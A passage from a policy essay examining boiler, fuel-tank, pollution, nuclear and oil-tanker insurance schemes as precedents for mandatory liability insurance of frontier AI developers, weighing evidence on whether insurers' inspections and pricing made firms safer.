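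It is hard to say how much this arrangement reduced explosions. Boiler explosions are far rarer now than in the nineteenth century, but better steel, automatic controls, the ASME code and state inspection also came in over that period. The figure of one explosion every four days comes from an insurer's own history and isn't adjusted for the number of boilers in use. The low losses of 1869 are weak evidence too, because a company that insures only boilers in good repair will have few explosions even if its inspections improve nothing. The Hartford company did require owners to make repairs before it would insure them, which probably prevented some accidents, but there was no comparison group to measure the effect against.

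### A comparison group for fuel tanks

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required owners of underground fuel tanks, such as petrol stations, to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from either a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up almost identical funds. Owners typically paid $100 a year for each tank, however old or rusty it was, and a fuel tax paid for the rest. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the funds in Michigan and Illinois insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

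*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared what happened next, using state records of about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003. Studies of insurance often cannot separate moral hazard from adverse selection, but this was much less of a problem here because the funds were so cheap that practically every owner used them, and after 1995 no owner in Michigan could use one.

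| State | Cover for new leaks after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 (61%) |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 (46%) |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 (49%) |

Leaks fell everywhere, largely because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this meant about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, that saved around $400 million.

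The private premiums explain why owners acted. Zurich, a large insurer, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them now instead of a year later. Yin and colleagues estimate that doing a $100,000 replacement a year earlier costs the owner about $2,700, which is less than the premium savings. In Illinois, replacing the tanks early did not reduce the owner's fees.

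About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. They cut their number of tanks by 16%, while similar stations in the other two states hardly changed theirs. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. Those in Michigan had been leakier than those in Illinois, and the leakiest closed sooner, although the share of stations that closed was no larger in Michigan.

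The state funds could in principle have refused to pay for leaks when tank owners had broken the technical rules. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that funds with this power did not necessarily use it, because owners and legislators regarded the money as an entitlement and refusing it would leave the pollution in the ground. Private insurers were stricter. Years before the EPA's new standards became binding on old tanks, many insurers refused to cover tanks that did not meet them.

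Private insurance might also have led Michigan's owners to hide leaks, in which case the figures would understate the number of leaks. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, though they admit that good data on unreported leaks are hard to find. State inspectors visited 30–40% of facilities in Michigan and Illinois each year, the state required a test for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers usually tested the soil before they bought a station. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a federal penalty of $11,000 a day. Owners also had to declare past leaks in detail to renew a policy, and the insurer could rescind the policy if the declaration left one out.

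Reporting a leak cost an owner little by comparison. Zurich raised the premium by 10–20% after a leak, which comes to at most about $1,100 a year even for three of its most expensive tanks, and it paid for most of the clean-up if the owner reported the leak. The firm in the earlier formula, by contrast, could save millions by lying and had an even chance of not being caught.

### How far to trust the tank result

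The comparison rests on one state's change of policy. The study's margins of error account for leaks that officials recorded wrongly, but not for anything else that happened in Michigan around 1995. Yin and colleagues looked for other explanations, such as a wave of closures, and found none that fit. They also asked for the study to be repeated in the nine other states that had since closed their funds. The installation date was missing for 14% of tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana, so the figures on tank age are less reliable than the count of leaks.

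Michigan also had the oldest tanks and the highest leak rate at the start, so it had the most room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 facilities. By that comparison, private insurance prevented roughly 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200. The benefit is still substantial, but its estimated size depends a good deal on the comparison used.

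More important for AI, the study compares risk-priced insurance with flat-priced insurance, not insured owners with uninsured ones. Michigan's owners had similar cover before and after 1995, so the change in pricing gave them a reason to take care without giving them a new reason to be careless. Frontier developers would be moving from little or no catastrophe cover to a lot of it, so firms that previously had no cover are a better comparison. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that insurance can also do better than fines, which small firms escape through bankruptcy, and safety rules, which firms ignore.

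### Pollution insurance in China

China introduced environmental liability insurance in stages, so researchers could compare firms that it reached at different times. *New evidence of moral hazard* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) found that the insurance significantly reduced firms' efforts to treat water pollution, though less so in regions where the authorities supervised firms strictly. *The Impact of Insurance on Pollution Emissions* (Shi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results, but Trout reads them as showing a weak improvement at best.

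Shenzhen's results were more mixed. The city required 1,066 companies in ten industries to buy pollution insurance, according to the Paulson Institute's *Shenzhen Establishes Pilot for Mandatory Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance*. Cassidy, Wu and Zhang's *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China* compared the city's electroplating and circuit-board makers with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no mandate. Environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72%, although only about half of the firms bought the required insurance.

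Firms that stayed uninsured improved too, perhaps because they expected a record of violations to raise their premiums if they later bought insurance. Within the industry, insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones. Cassidy and colleagues find some evidence that this was because insurance made firms slightly less careful (moral hazard), not because riskier firms were more likely to buy it (adverse selection). Even so, the prospect of a premium based on their record seems to have made firms more careful.

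Trout attributes the gap between the American and Chinese results to the size of the losses. Insurers work harder on a few large risks than on many small ones because each policy costs money to examine, and industry insiders told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. That seems right about insurers, but it does not explain the Michigan result. Trout groups tank leaks with oil spills as catastrophic risks, yet losses from tank leaks were also small and frequent. The average leak cost $125,000 to clean up, and Michigan had six or seven a year for every 100 facilities.

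A better explanation is what the insurers could see. A tank's age and number of walls are easy to check and predict leaks well. One study of several hundred Californian sites, cited by Yin and colleagues, found that more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. But how carefully a factory treats its waste water can change from week to week, so an insurer would need to visit often to know.

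Chinese insurers also had little reason to make those visits. Until 2017 the pilot schemes covered sudden accidents but not gradual pollution, according to the reinsurer Peak Re's *Environmental liability on the verge of becoming compulsory in China*. Insurers therefore paid nothing when a factory slowly polluted a river. It is a little puzzling, then, that insurance led firms to treat their water less. Perhaps treatment also prevented sudden spills, or perhaps managers thought their insurance covered more than it did.

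### From boilers to AI developers

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, cites boilers as a precedent for having insurers check AI developers. He argues that an insurer would inspect properly because it pays if it is wrong, though he adds that this incentive is not sufficient by itself. The boiler and tank cases suggest that what there is to inspect also matters a great deal.

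A boiler inspector checks a boiler against a written code. Frontier models have no code of comparable detail, but that need not rule out inspection, since the Hartford company inspected boilers for nearly fifty years before the ASME code existed. Boilers were exploding every few days, however, and its inspectors could draw on what engineers found in the pieces. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have to decide which defects matter before it had seen many of the accidents they cause.

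Weil proposes basing premiums on what an insurer can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used to train a model, the results of safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys it. Computing power is the most like a tank's age, because it would be hard for a developer to disguise. Zurich could charge ten times as much for an old tank because engineers knew that old tanks leak, but nobody has loss records showing how much more dangerous a model becomes when its developer doubles the computing power.

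Boilers and fuel tanks also change slowly. Steel takes years to corrode, so an inspector who comes once a year will usually be in time, and an owner can hardly replace a boiler without the inspector noticing. An AI developer can train a new model on the same computers within months. Weil proposes insuring the developer rather than the individual model, and repeating the underwriting after a significant change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let the public download a model. That is sensible, but the insurer would have to learn of the change, probably from the developer unless it had its own people inside the company.

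A developer's safety depends largely on how its staff behave, including whether they guard the model against theft, run the awkward tests, and act on bad results. In this, a developer resembles the Chinese factory more than the Michigan petrol station. Boiler inspectors look at conduct when they read the logs, but they can also open the boiler to check that the logs are true.

The legal arrangement would be easier to copy than the inspection. A government could license individual inspectors who work for insurers, have them sign their findings as true, require the insurer to send those findings to a regulator, and keep the power to withhold a certificate. None of this depends on the insurer pricing the risk correctly. Weil argues that the government could oversee insurers without any AI expertise of its own, by setting the minimum cover and checking that insurers are solvent. Boilers are a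 weak precedent for that part of his plan, because the states that accept insurers' reports also employ inspectors who know enough about boilers to overrule the insurers.

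## Nuclear power: compulsory cover, a single insurance pool and confidential peer review

A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, requires operators of American nuclear power reactors to insure against a possible catastrophe. Their insurers have provided this cover since the 1950s with hardly any losses to learn from, whereas insurers of boilers and fuel tanks could learn from frequent and fairly small losses. An insurer of AI catastrophes would start in much the same position as the nuclear insurers.

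### How the insurers came in

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in the 1950s, insurers had good reason to stay away. They had few reactors to spread the risk over and no past accidents to set premiums from, and a single accident could cost more than any insurer could pay. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress whose insurance chapter comes largely from the nuclear insurers, notes that insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover. Electricity companies were also wary, because one accident could ruin them.

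The insurers' solution was to form a pool in 1956. Each company took a fixed share of every policy, and none had to cover another's share if it defaulted. Together they offered $60 million of cover. Congress then added $500 million of federal money and capped total liability for any one accident at $560 million. It has renewed the Act several times, most recently in 2024, when it extended it to the end of 2065.

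The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), is still the only one selling nuclear liability insurance in the United States, and all other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. Its members have become more comfortable keeping the risk themselves. They kept 66% of the exposure under each policy in 2019, up from 31% in 1998, and passed on the rest. But the policy limit has not kept up with inflation, despite six decades without a catastrophe. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the 1957 limit of $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 prices, while the limit in 2019 was $450 million.

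### Who pays after an accident

A charge on the whole industry has replaced the federal money, at least for large reactors. The figures below come from the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

| Source of money | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy for the site | $500 million | ANI's members |
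| Charge after an accident that exceeds the policy | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors | The operators of all the reactors |
| Surcharge if that may not be enough | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all | The operators of all the reactors |
| Anything above the cap of roughly $16 billion | Not fixed | Congress decides whether to provide relief |

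Operators pay the industry charge only if an accident happens, and they can spread it over several years. The charge is the same for every reactor of 100 megawatts or more (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so the operator that caused the accident pays no more per reactor than the others.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm to the public. ANI pays the first $500 million, and the remaining $9.5 billion is split among the 95 reactors, at $100 million each. If the company at fault owns only one reactor, it pays 1% of the harm. In the earlier illustration, cutting the yearly chance of such an accident from 2% to 1% saved a firm with $1 billion in assets $10 million a year in expected liability. Under the industry charge, the same precaution would save the one-reactor company only $1 million a year.

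So the charge gives an operator rather little reason to look after its own plant. It does give the owners of the other 94 reactors, who would pay $9.4 billion between them, a strong reason to care how that plant is doing. (An operator has other reasons for care, of course, since a serious accident would probably destroy its reactor.)

Nobody has ever paid the charge. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation, well within the $140 million then available. After the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't spend. Some families sent money back. The scheme worked well for these victims, but the accident was too small to test most of it.

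The site policy also covers anyone else who might be liable, such as the maker of a faulty valve. Under this arrangement, called channelling, victims can claim on a single policy. If every supplier instead bought its own nuclear cover, one accident could trigger dozens of policies at once, and insurers would have to offer less on each.

Operators and insurers also give up most of their usual legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the Act's term for the worst accidents, judged by the radiation released and the damage done. Victims then need only show that the release of nuclear material harmed them. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island did not qualify.

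### What the pool can find out about a plant

ANI has so few claims to study that it has to assess risk by examining the plants. Its engineering department includes people trained in engineering, plant operations and radiation protection, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering*. They inspect reactors and review incidents and planned modifications. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the inspections as a way to reduce risk and to gather information for underwriting and setting rates. This work begins while a plant is still being designed. *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), by the insurance broker WTW, presents such reviews as a little-noticed step that determines whether new projects go ahead.

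The insurance contract lets the engineers act on what they find. The NRC prints a model policy in its regulations, which still names the agency's predecessor. Under this policy, the insurers rely on the operator's written statements, much as Travelers did with ICS, but they may also inspect the plant and its books at any time. If their representative finds something unduly dangerous, he can ask the operator to correct it without delay. If the operator refuses, he can suspend the cover by notifying the operator and the federal regulator. The suspension takes effect at midnight on the regulator's next business day.

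This is a much stronger check on a false statement than the threat of rescission after a disaster. An operator that lied would have to keep lying to engineers who can read its records. A suspension would also leave the operator without the cover its licence requires, and the regulator would already know the reason for the suspension.

The premium is a weaker tool because it usually depends most on a reactor's size and location, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, and an operator can do little about either after building the plant. ANI's underwriters also consider the reactor's type, use and containment, and its operating history, which includes releases of radiation, abnormal events and its record with the regulator. They compare each reactor's performance with the others' and give a credit or add a charge, an adjustment known as the Engineering Rating Factor.

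The amounts are also small. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. If a poor record raised that by half, the operator would pay another $550,000 a year, which is little for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity.

Operators also get back much of what they pay in premiums. ANI puts roughly three-quarters of each premium into a reserve for claims, holds it for ten years, and then refunds part of it based on the whole industry's claims record. Operators got back 70% of their 2008 premiums in 2018. An operator's refund, like its charge after an accident, therefore depends mainly on how other operators behave.

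*Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) presents evidence that liability and property premiums are related to key measures of nuclear safety. This could mean that premiums make operators more careful, but ANI sets premiums partly from a plant's safety record, so the two would be related even if no operator had ever changed anything to get a discount.

### The utilities' mutual and its peer reviewers

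ANI covers harm to the public. Cleaning up the site is a separate cost, and at Three Mile Island it came to about $1 billion, far more than the public's claims. After the accident, the NRC required operators to carry property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, to stabilise and decontaminate a damaged reactor. Only one insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells this insurance. NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders.

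NEIL's members depend on each other's solvency and safety. The rating agency AM Best reports that NEIL can charge each member ten times its annual premium if losses are heavy, though it never has. To ensure that members can pay, NEIL requires an investment-grade credit rating or collateral. It also uses a panel of nuclear engineers to help prevent losses. In 2019 NEIL reinsured 27% of ANI's liability exposure, so the utilities bore part of the cost of each other's accidents even below the policy limit.

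NEIL requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO evaluates each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants. The teams watch crews at work, interview people, and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the NRC's legal minimum. INPO then gives the plant an overall grade, which can affect what NEIL charges.

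The standard account of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1996). The title refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when an accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Rees describes meetings at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how every company's plants had scored. An executive whose plants had scored badly had to sit among peers who had reason to be angry with him.

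Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that both Rees and Gudgel found INPO very effective. Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), uses nuclear power as a case of insurance driving firms to manage risk. American plants became much safer and more reliable after 1979. But the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience over the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, or how much of INPO's influence came from insurance.

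### Whether secrecy makes operators candid

INPO does not publish its plant evaluations or grades. Supporters of this confidentiality argue that people speak more freely when their words will not reach a newspaper, a court or an opponent of the plant. A shift supervisor who admits that his crew skips a step in a procedure can help another plant avoid the same mistake, but he has reason to keep quiet if the admission could lead to a fine.

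That is plausible, and INPO's reviewers are also hard to fool, since many of them do the same job elsewhere. Still, the evidence comes mostly from people who run or belong to the system, and nobody has compared it with an otherwise similar system that publishes its findings. Although confidentiality makes it easier for operators to admit faults, it also makes it easier for them to ignore the reviewers' advice.

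The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows this second effect. INPO had warned the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, about poor management, but the company did not act. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took the exceptional step of sharing its criticisms with the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

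Trout rightly cites the episode, from Rees, as evidence of INPO's power, but INPO used that power only after the regulator had closed the plant. While the warnings stayed private, people living near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing about them.

A federal appeals court considered this trade-off in 1992. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a public-interest group, had asked the NRC for INPO's reports on incidents at plants, which INPO had given the agency voluntarily on condition that they stay confidential. The court allowed the NRC to refuse, holding that information a company volunteers to the government is exempt from disclosure if the company would not ordinarily make it public. One reason was that the government might otherwise stop receiving such information. The regulator thus learns more than it could if it published everything, but it cannot show the public all the evidence behind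 its judgment.

However, nuclear operators must also report many kinds of events to the NRC, which publishes most of the reports along with its own inspection findings. The NRC keeps inspectors permanently at operating plants, can fine a company or close its reactor, and requires the information it receives to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The case for keeping INPO's reviews secret would be much weaker if they replaced this public record instead of adding to it.

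Even with all of these inspectors, one operator misled its regulator. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. A few months earlier the operator, FirstEnergy, had persuaded the NRC to let the plant run longer before an inspection. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency. The plant had the same insurance and peer review as any other, but the damage was exposed by an inspection that the NRC had pressed for, and the false statements were punished under criminal law.

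### Trout's case for copying the model

Trout argues that developers of frontier models should bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Strict liability means victims would not have to prove the developer was careless. Exclusive liability means only the developer would owe them damages, and limited liability means the law would cap the total. Developers would have to insure against this liability. A statute could define Critical AI Occurrences by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (a biological weapon, for example), or the things harmed, such as a power grid.

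He gives several reasons for the mandate besides developers' limited ability to pay. One is the winner's curse, meaning that the developers who push ahead fastest may be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay now for a distant loss that they discount. A mandate also stops the safest developers from dropping out of the insurance market.

Trout also expects a pool to do more to prevent accidents than competing insurers would. An insurer that pays for safety research usually helps its rivals as much as itself, and one that presses its customers to be safer may lose them. A pool that covers the whole industry has neither problem. Trout expects it to model how accidents could happen, monitor developers, pay for research, offer safety advice and lobby for stricter regulation. ANI does several of these things. Trout does not think insurance can fully replace regulation,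 and he leaves strictly uninsurable risks to the government.

### The cap as a subsidy

The most obvious objection to a cap is that it lets an industry impose costs on other people without paying for them. Suppose a reactor accident could do $100 billion of harm, which leaves $84 billion above the cap. The NRC aims to keep the chance of a large early release of radiation below 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. At 1 in 100,000, the expected harm above the cap is $840,000 a year for each reactor, not far below the average premium. At 1 in 10,000, it is $8.4 million. The size of the subsidy therefore depends on a probability that insurers have no good way to measure.

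The owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011, has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, several times the American cap. Horst's *The Economics of Nuclear Power* models how liability limits act as implicit subsidies and revises earlier estimates of their size and effects. Some critics would abolish the whole arrangement. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a paper from a free-market research institute, argues that market conditions should determine both insurance and safety.

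Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits liability in practice, so a legal cap set well above a developer's assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, makes the developer answer for more harm than it otherwise would. He adds that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also thinks that raising the cap much beyond about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

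The reply is convincing for a firm with few assets, but much less so for a rich one. An American nuclear operator pays at most about $166 million per reactor towards the public's losses. The largest utilities own far more than that, so the cap limits their share to less than they could lose in bankruptcy. A $200 billion cap would likewise protect a company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, which is worth much more. Trout also offers no evidence for the $200 billion figure. Furthermore, reducing an activity could be a benefit if it does more expected harm than good.

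### Where the comparison breaks down

ANI knows where every reactor is and can send an engineer to it, whereas a model is a file that its developer, a customer or a thief can run on computers anywhere. Exclusive liability would still give victims one party to claim against, but it would also free customers and computing companies from paying for harm that they might have prevented. Trout answers that developers can usually avoid harm at the lowest cost, especially as models act more independently. That seems less true when a customer removes a model's safeguards on purpose.

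Reactors, like boilers, also change slowly, so ANI can compare a plant with others of the same type that have run for decades. An insurer of frontier models would have no such fleet to compare them with. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed more flexible reactor licensing, its most comprehensive overhaul in decades, partly to suit new kinds of reactor. ANI's engineers will have less experience with these reactors, so how they manage will be a better guide to AI insurance than their work on existing plants.

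Engineers can estimate the limits of a reactor accident. They know how much radioactive material a reactor contains, and they can model how pumps and valves might fail and where the wind would carry a release. Trout expects AI insurers to build causal models too, but they would have to do so with a weaker understanding of how AI systems fail. Some of the accidents they worry about could also spread across the world rather than stay within one region.

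Peer review would be harder as well. For most of INPO's first two decades, utilities had local monopolies, so an engineer from one company could study another's plant without helping a competitor. AI developers sell to the same customers, and a visitor who learned how a rival tests its models might also learn how it builds them. Trout argues in his later paper that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, which would give developers a common interest like the utilities'. But the utilities founded INPO only after the accident. A mutual with charges shared among AI developers could create some of that interest before an accident.

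The NRC may be the hardest part of this system to copy. ANI uses a plant's regulatory record to set its premium, tells the NRC when it suspends cover, and relies on the NRC to enforce the requirement to insure. INPO's private warnings had influence at Peach Bottom because the NRC had already closed the plant. Without a similar agency, a pool of AI insurers could still demand access to developers' test results, but it would have no independent inspection record to check them against.

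## Oil tankers: an insurance duty that states enforce on each other's ships

Unlike a nuclear reactor, which stays in one country where one regulator can close it, an oil tanker may have a Liberian flag, a Greek owner and a British insurer when it spills its cargo on a French beach. The owner may have no assets in France for a court to seize. Governments took up this problem after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End on 18 March 1967 and polluted the shores of Britain and France. *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* describes the 1969 treaty on civil liability for oil pollution as a direct consequence of the spill. The revised text is in the Centre for International Law's *1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (1992).

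The treaty requires tanker owners to carry insurance. It has no inspectors of its own, so member states check each other's ships.

### How the certificate works

A tanker's registered owner is liable for pollution damage even if nobody was careless. Victims generally cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the charterer or the ship's manager. In return, the owner can limit what it owes according to the size of the ship. The limit is roughly $70 million for a tanker of 80,000 gross tons and about $125 million for the largest tankers. An owner loses the limit if it caused the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that damage was likely.

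Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance, or a similar guarantee, up to its liability limit. The insurer gives the owner a declaration of cover, called a Blue Card. The owner takes it to the country where the ship is registered (the flag state), which issues a certificate naming the ship, the owner, the insurer and the expiry date. Owners renew these certificates every year when the insurance expires, often on 20 February, according to MarineLink's *Wakashio Spill Highlights Importance of Adopting Latest International Legal Instruments*. The ship carries the certificate and the flag state keeps a copy.

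A state that belongs to the treaty must not let a tanker under its flag trade without an insurance certificate. Member states must also make sure that every tanker using their ports is insured, "wherever registered", so an owner gains little by registering in a country that never joined. Each member must accept another member's certificate as if it were its own. If a member doubts that the insurer could pay, it can ask to consult the issuing state.

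A port official can see from the certificate who will pay for a spill. It does not describe the ship's condition, which other treaties and inspections cover.

### The shipowners' clubs

Most of the Blue Cards come from the International Group of P&I Clubs, twelve mutual insurers owned by shipowners. P&I stands for protection and indemnity, the shipping industry's name for liability cover. The clubs insured about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage in 2021, according to the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Ship-source Oil Pollution in the Marine Environment* (2021).

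*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces the first shipowners' insurance club to 1855, when a new British law had exposed shipowners to claims that ordinary insurers did not want to cover. The clubs now share any claim above $10 million. Together they buy reinsurance that pays up to $3.1 billion on a single claim, and they have agreed to support one another beyond that, up to about $9 billion. A badly run ship can therefore cost its owner's competitors money, just as a badly run reactor can cost the other members of the nuclear utilities' mutual.

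A club's members must meet safety standards to stay insured, and the club can charge careless owners more or refuse to cover them. Clubs inspect ships themselves and also rely on classification societies, private bodies that check hulls and machinery against technical rules. Like a boiler inspector, a ship surveyor can measure how much steel has rusted away.

However, the shipowner pays the classification society, and the society seldom pays for an accident, whereas a club pays if the ship breaks up. The American Bureau of Shipping had classed the tanker *Prestige*, which sank off Spain in 2002. Spain sued the society in the United States and lost. An international compensation fund sued it in France. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports that a court in Bordeaux ruled in February 2025 that the fund had sued too late. The fund has appealed.

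Large tanker spills are much rarer than they were in the 1970s, and Afroze gives the clubs a good deal of credit for safer shipping. Double hulls, satellite navigation and stricter port inspections arrived over the same decades, so the clubs' contribution is hard to measure.

### Paying the victims of a dishonest owner

Suppose a shipowner falsely tells its club that it has repaired some corroded tanks. The tanks give way and the oil ruins a fishing village. Under ordinary insurance law, the club could rescind the policy, and the villagers would have to seek compensation from the owner.

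Article VII(8) of the treaty lets the villagers sue the club directly. The club can rely on the owner's limit and on most defences the owner would have had, such as an act of war. It cannot plead that the owner is bankrupt, which matters because clubs usually promise only to reimburse owners who have already paid. It can refuse to pay if the damage resulted from the owner's wilful misconduct, such as sinking the ship on purpose. The treaty bars every other defence the club could have used against the owner, including that the owner gave a false answer on the application.

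The insurer also cannot end cover quickly once it discovers the lie. Cover must continue for three months after the insurer notifies the authorities that hold the ship's records, unless the owner surrenders the certificate or obtains a new one.

Motor insurance law often protects victims in a similar way. The Council of Europe's 1959 *European Convention on Compulsory Insurance against Civil Liability* cites the rights of accident victims as a reason for compulsory cover. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held in *Fidelidade*, a Portuguese case, that false statements about who owned and usually drove a car could not deprive injured third parties of their claim on the insurer.

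American nuclear operators and their insurers mainly give up defences about fault, whereas the tanker rule deals with defences based on the insurance policy. Victims of an AI accident might need both protections, because the developer could deny carelessness and the insurer could deny cover.

Under these rules, the insurer has to pay even if its customer lied, but it may be able to recover the money from the customer afterwards, under the insurance contract or national law. The rules may therefore weaken the penalty for lying less than they seem to. The table compares the two rules for a spill that causes $50 million of harm, within the owner's limit, when the insurer can prove the lie and has a right to recover.

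| Owner's assets | What the law lets the insurer do | Victims receive | Owner loses | Insurer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | Rescind | $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $200 million | Pay, then recover from the owner | $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $2 million | Rescind | $2 million | $2 million | nothing |
| $2 million | Pay, then recover from the owner | $50 million | $2 million | $48 million |

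Lying costs the owner the same under either rule, but the rules differ in who bears the $48 million that a poor owner cannot pay. Such owners are common because shipping groups often put each ship in a separate company, whose main asset may have sunk by the time anyone sues. An insurer that has to pay such a loss has a much stronger reason to have the ship surveyed before insuring it. In a mutual, the other shipowners bear the loss, so they also have reason to demand a survey.

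In practice, the owner's penalty is probably somewhat weaker, because lawsuits are slow and an insurer may settle for less than it could prove in court. The bigger assumption in the table is that the insurer can come up with $50 million.

### Insurers that do not pay

An insurer can also be judgment-proof. When the tanker *Alfa I* sank near Piraeus in 2012, its insurer did not pay. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which are financed by companies that receive oil by sea, exist partly for such cases. They settled the main clean-up bill for €12 million and tried to recover the owner's liability limit, about €5.3 million, from the insurer. The Bank of Greece revoked the insurer's licence in 2018. Comité Maritime International recounts that by 2025 buyers had come forward for two of the insurer's buildings, at about €575,000 in total. After another tanker, the *Nesa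 R3*, sank off Oman in 2013, both the owner and the insurer refused to pay, and IOPC Funds (2025) report that they are unlikely to recover anything.

In December 2024 the container ship *Amnah* sank at a dock near Istanbul. The Comoros had certified the ship's insurance under a sister treaty on ships' fuel, relying on a Chilean insurer's policy. The harbour master's office had verified the policy on the insurer's website. After the sinking, the insurer denied having issued the policy and paid nothing, and the port operator had to remove the ship.

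The Norwegian firm Ro Marine was not a licensed insurer. Its website listed at least 30 tankers under Western sanctions, and its certificates were shown to Russian port authorities, according to Reuters' *Firm Issued Fake Insurance for Russian Oil Tankers, Norway's FSA Says* (2025). In September 2024 someone abroad emailed Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, about a letter that appeared to come from the regulator and vouched for Ro Marine as a ship's insurer. The letter cited a Norwegian law that does not exist, and its signatory had never worked at Finanstilsynet. The regulator ordered the firm to stop in March 2025. TradeWinds reported charges against four people and cited Danish and Norwegian journalists who said that the firm had supplied papers for more than 250 ships and that there was no evidence it had the assets to pay a claim. Ro Marine told Reuters that it followed the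 rules and that the sanctioned ships had appeared on its website by mistake.

The forgery was crude, and one email to the regulator exposed it. Port officials can easily check whether one of the main clubs insures a ship, because those clubs publish the names of the ships they cover. Other liability insurers do not routinely do so, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). Since 2024 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has advised states to verify insurers outside the International Group before accepting a certificate.

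After the *Amnah*, Türkiye went further and told insurers of foreign ships to apply for approval and show that they had a local representative, online verification, reinsurance and a credit rating. In November 2025 it also asked other governments to share their lists of reliable insurers. The minutes record wide sympathy but little agreement (IOPC Funds, 2025). One delegation feared that doubtful insurers would get onto a shared list and look respectable, and added that national law might give it no clear ground for refusing an insurer. Others worried about keeping the list accurate, being liable for mistakes in it, and seeming to endorse some companies over others. The delegations left the matter to the IMO.

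Every member state must accept certificates issued by the others, but members have never agreed on whose insurance is good enough. The flag state, where the ship is registered, decides that, and some flag states earn fees from registering ships that stricter countries would turn away.

### Insurance as a lever, and the ships that escape it

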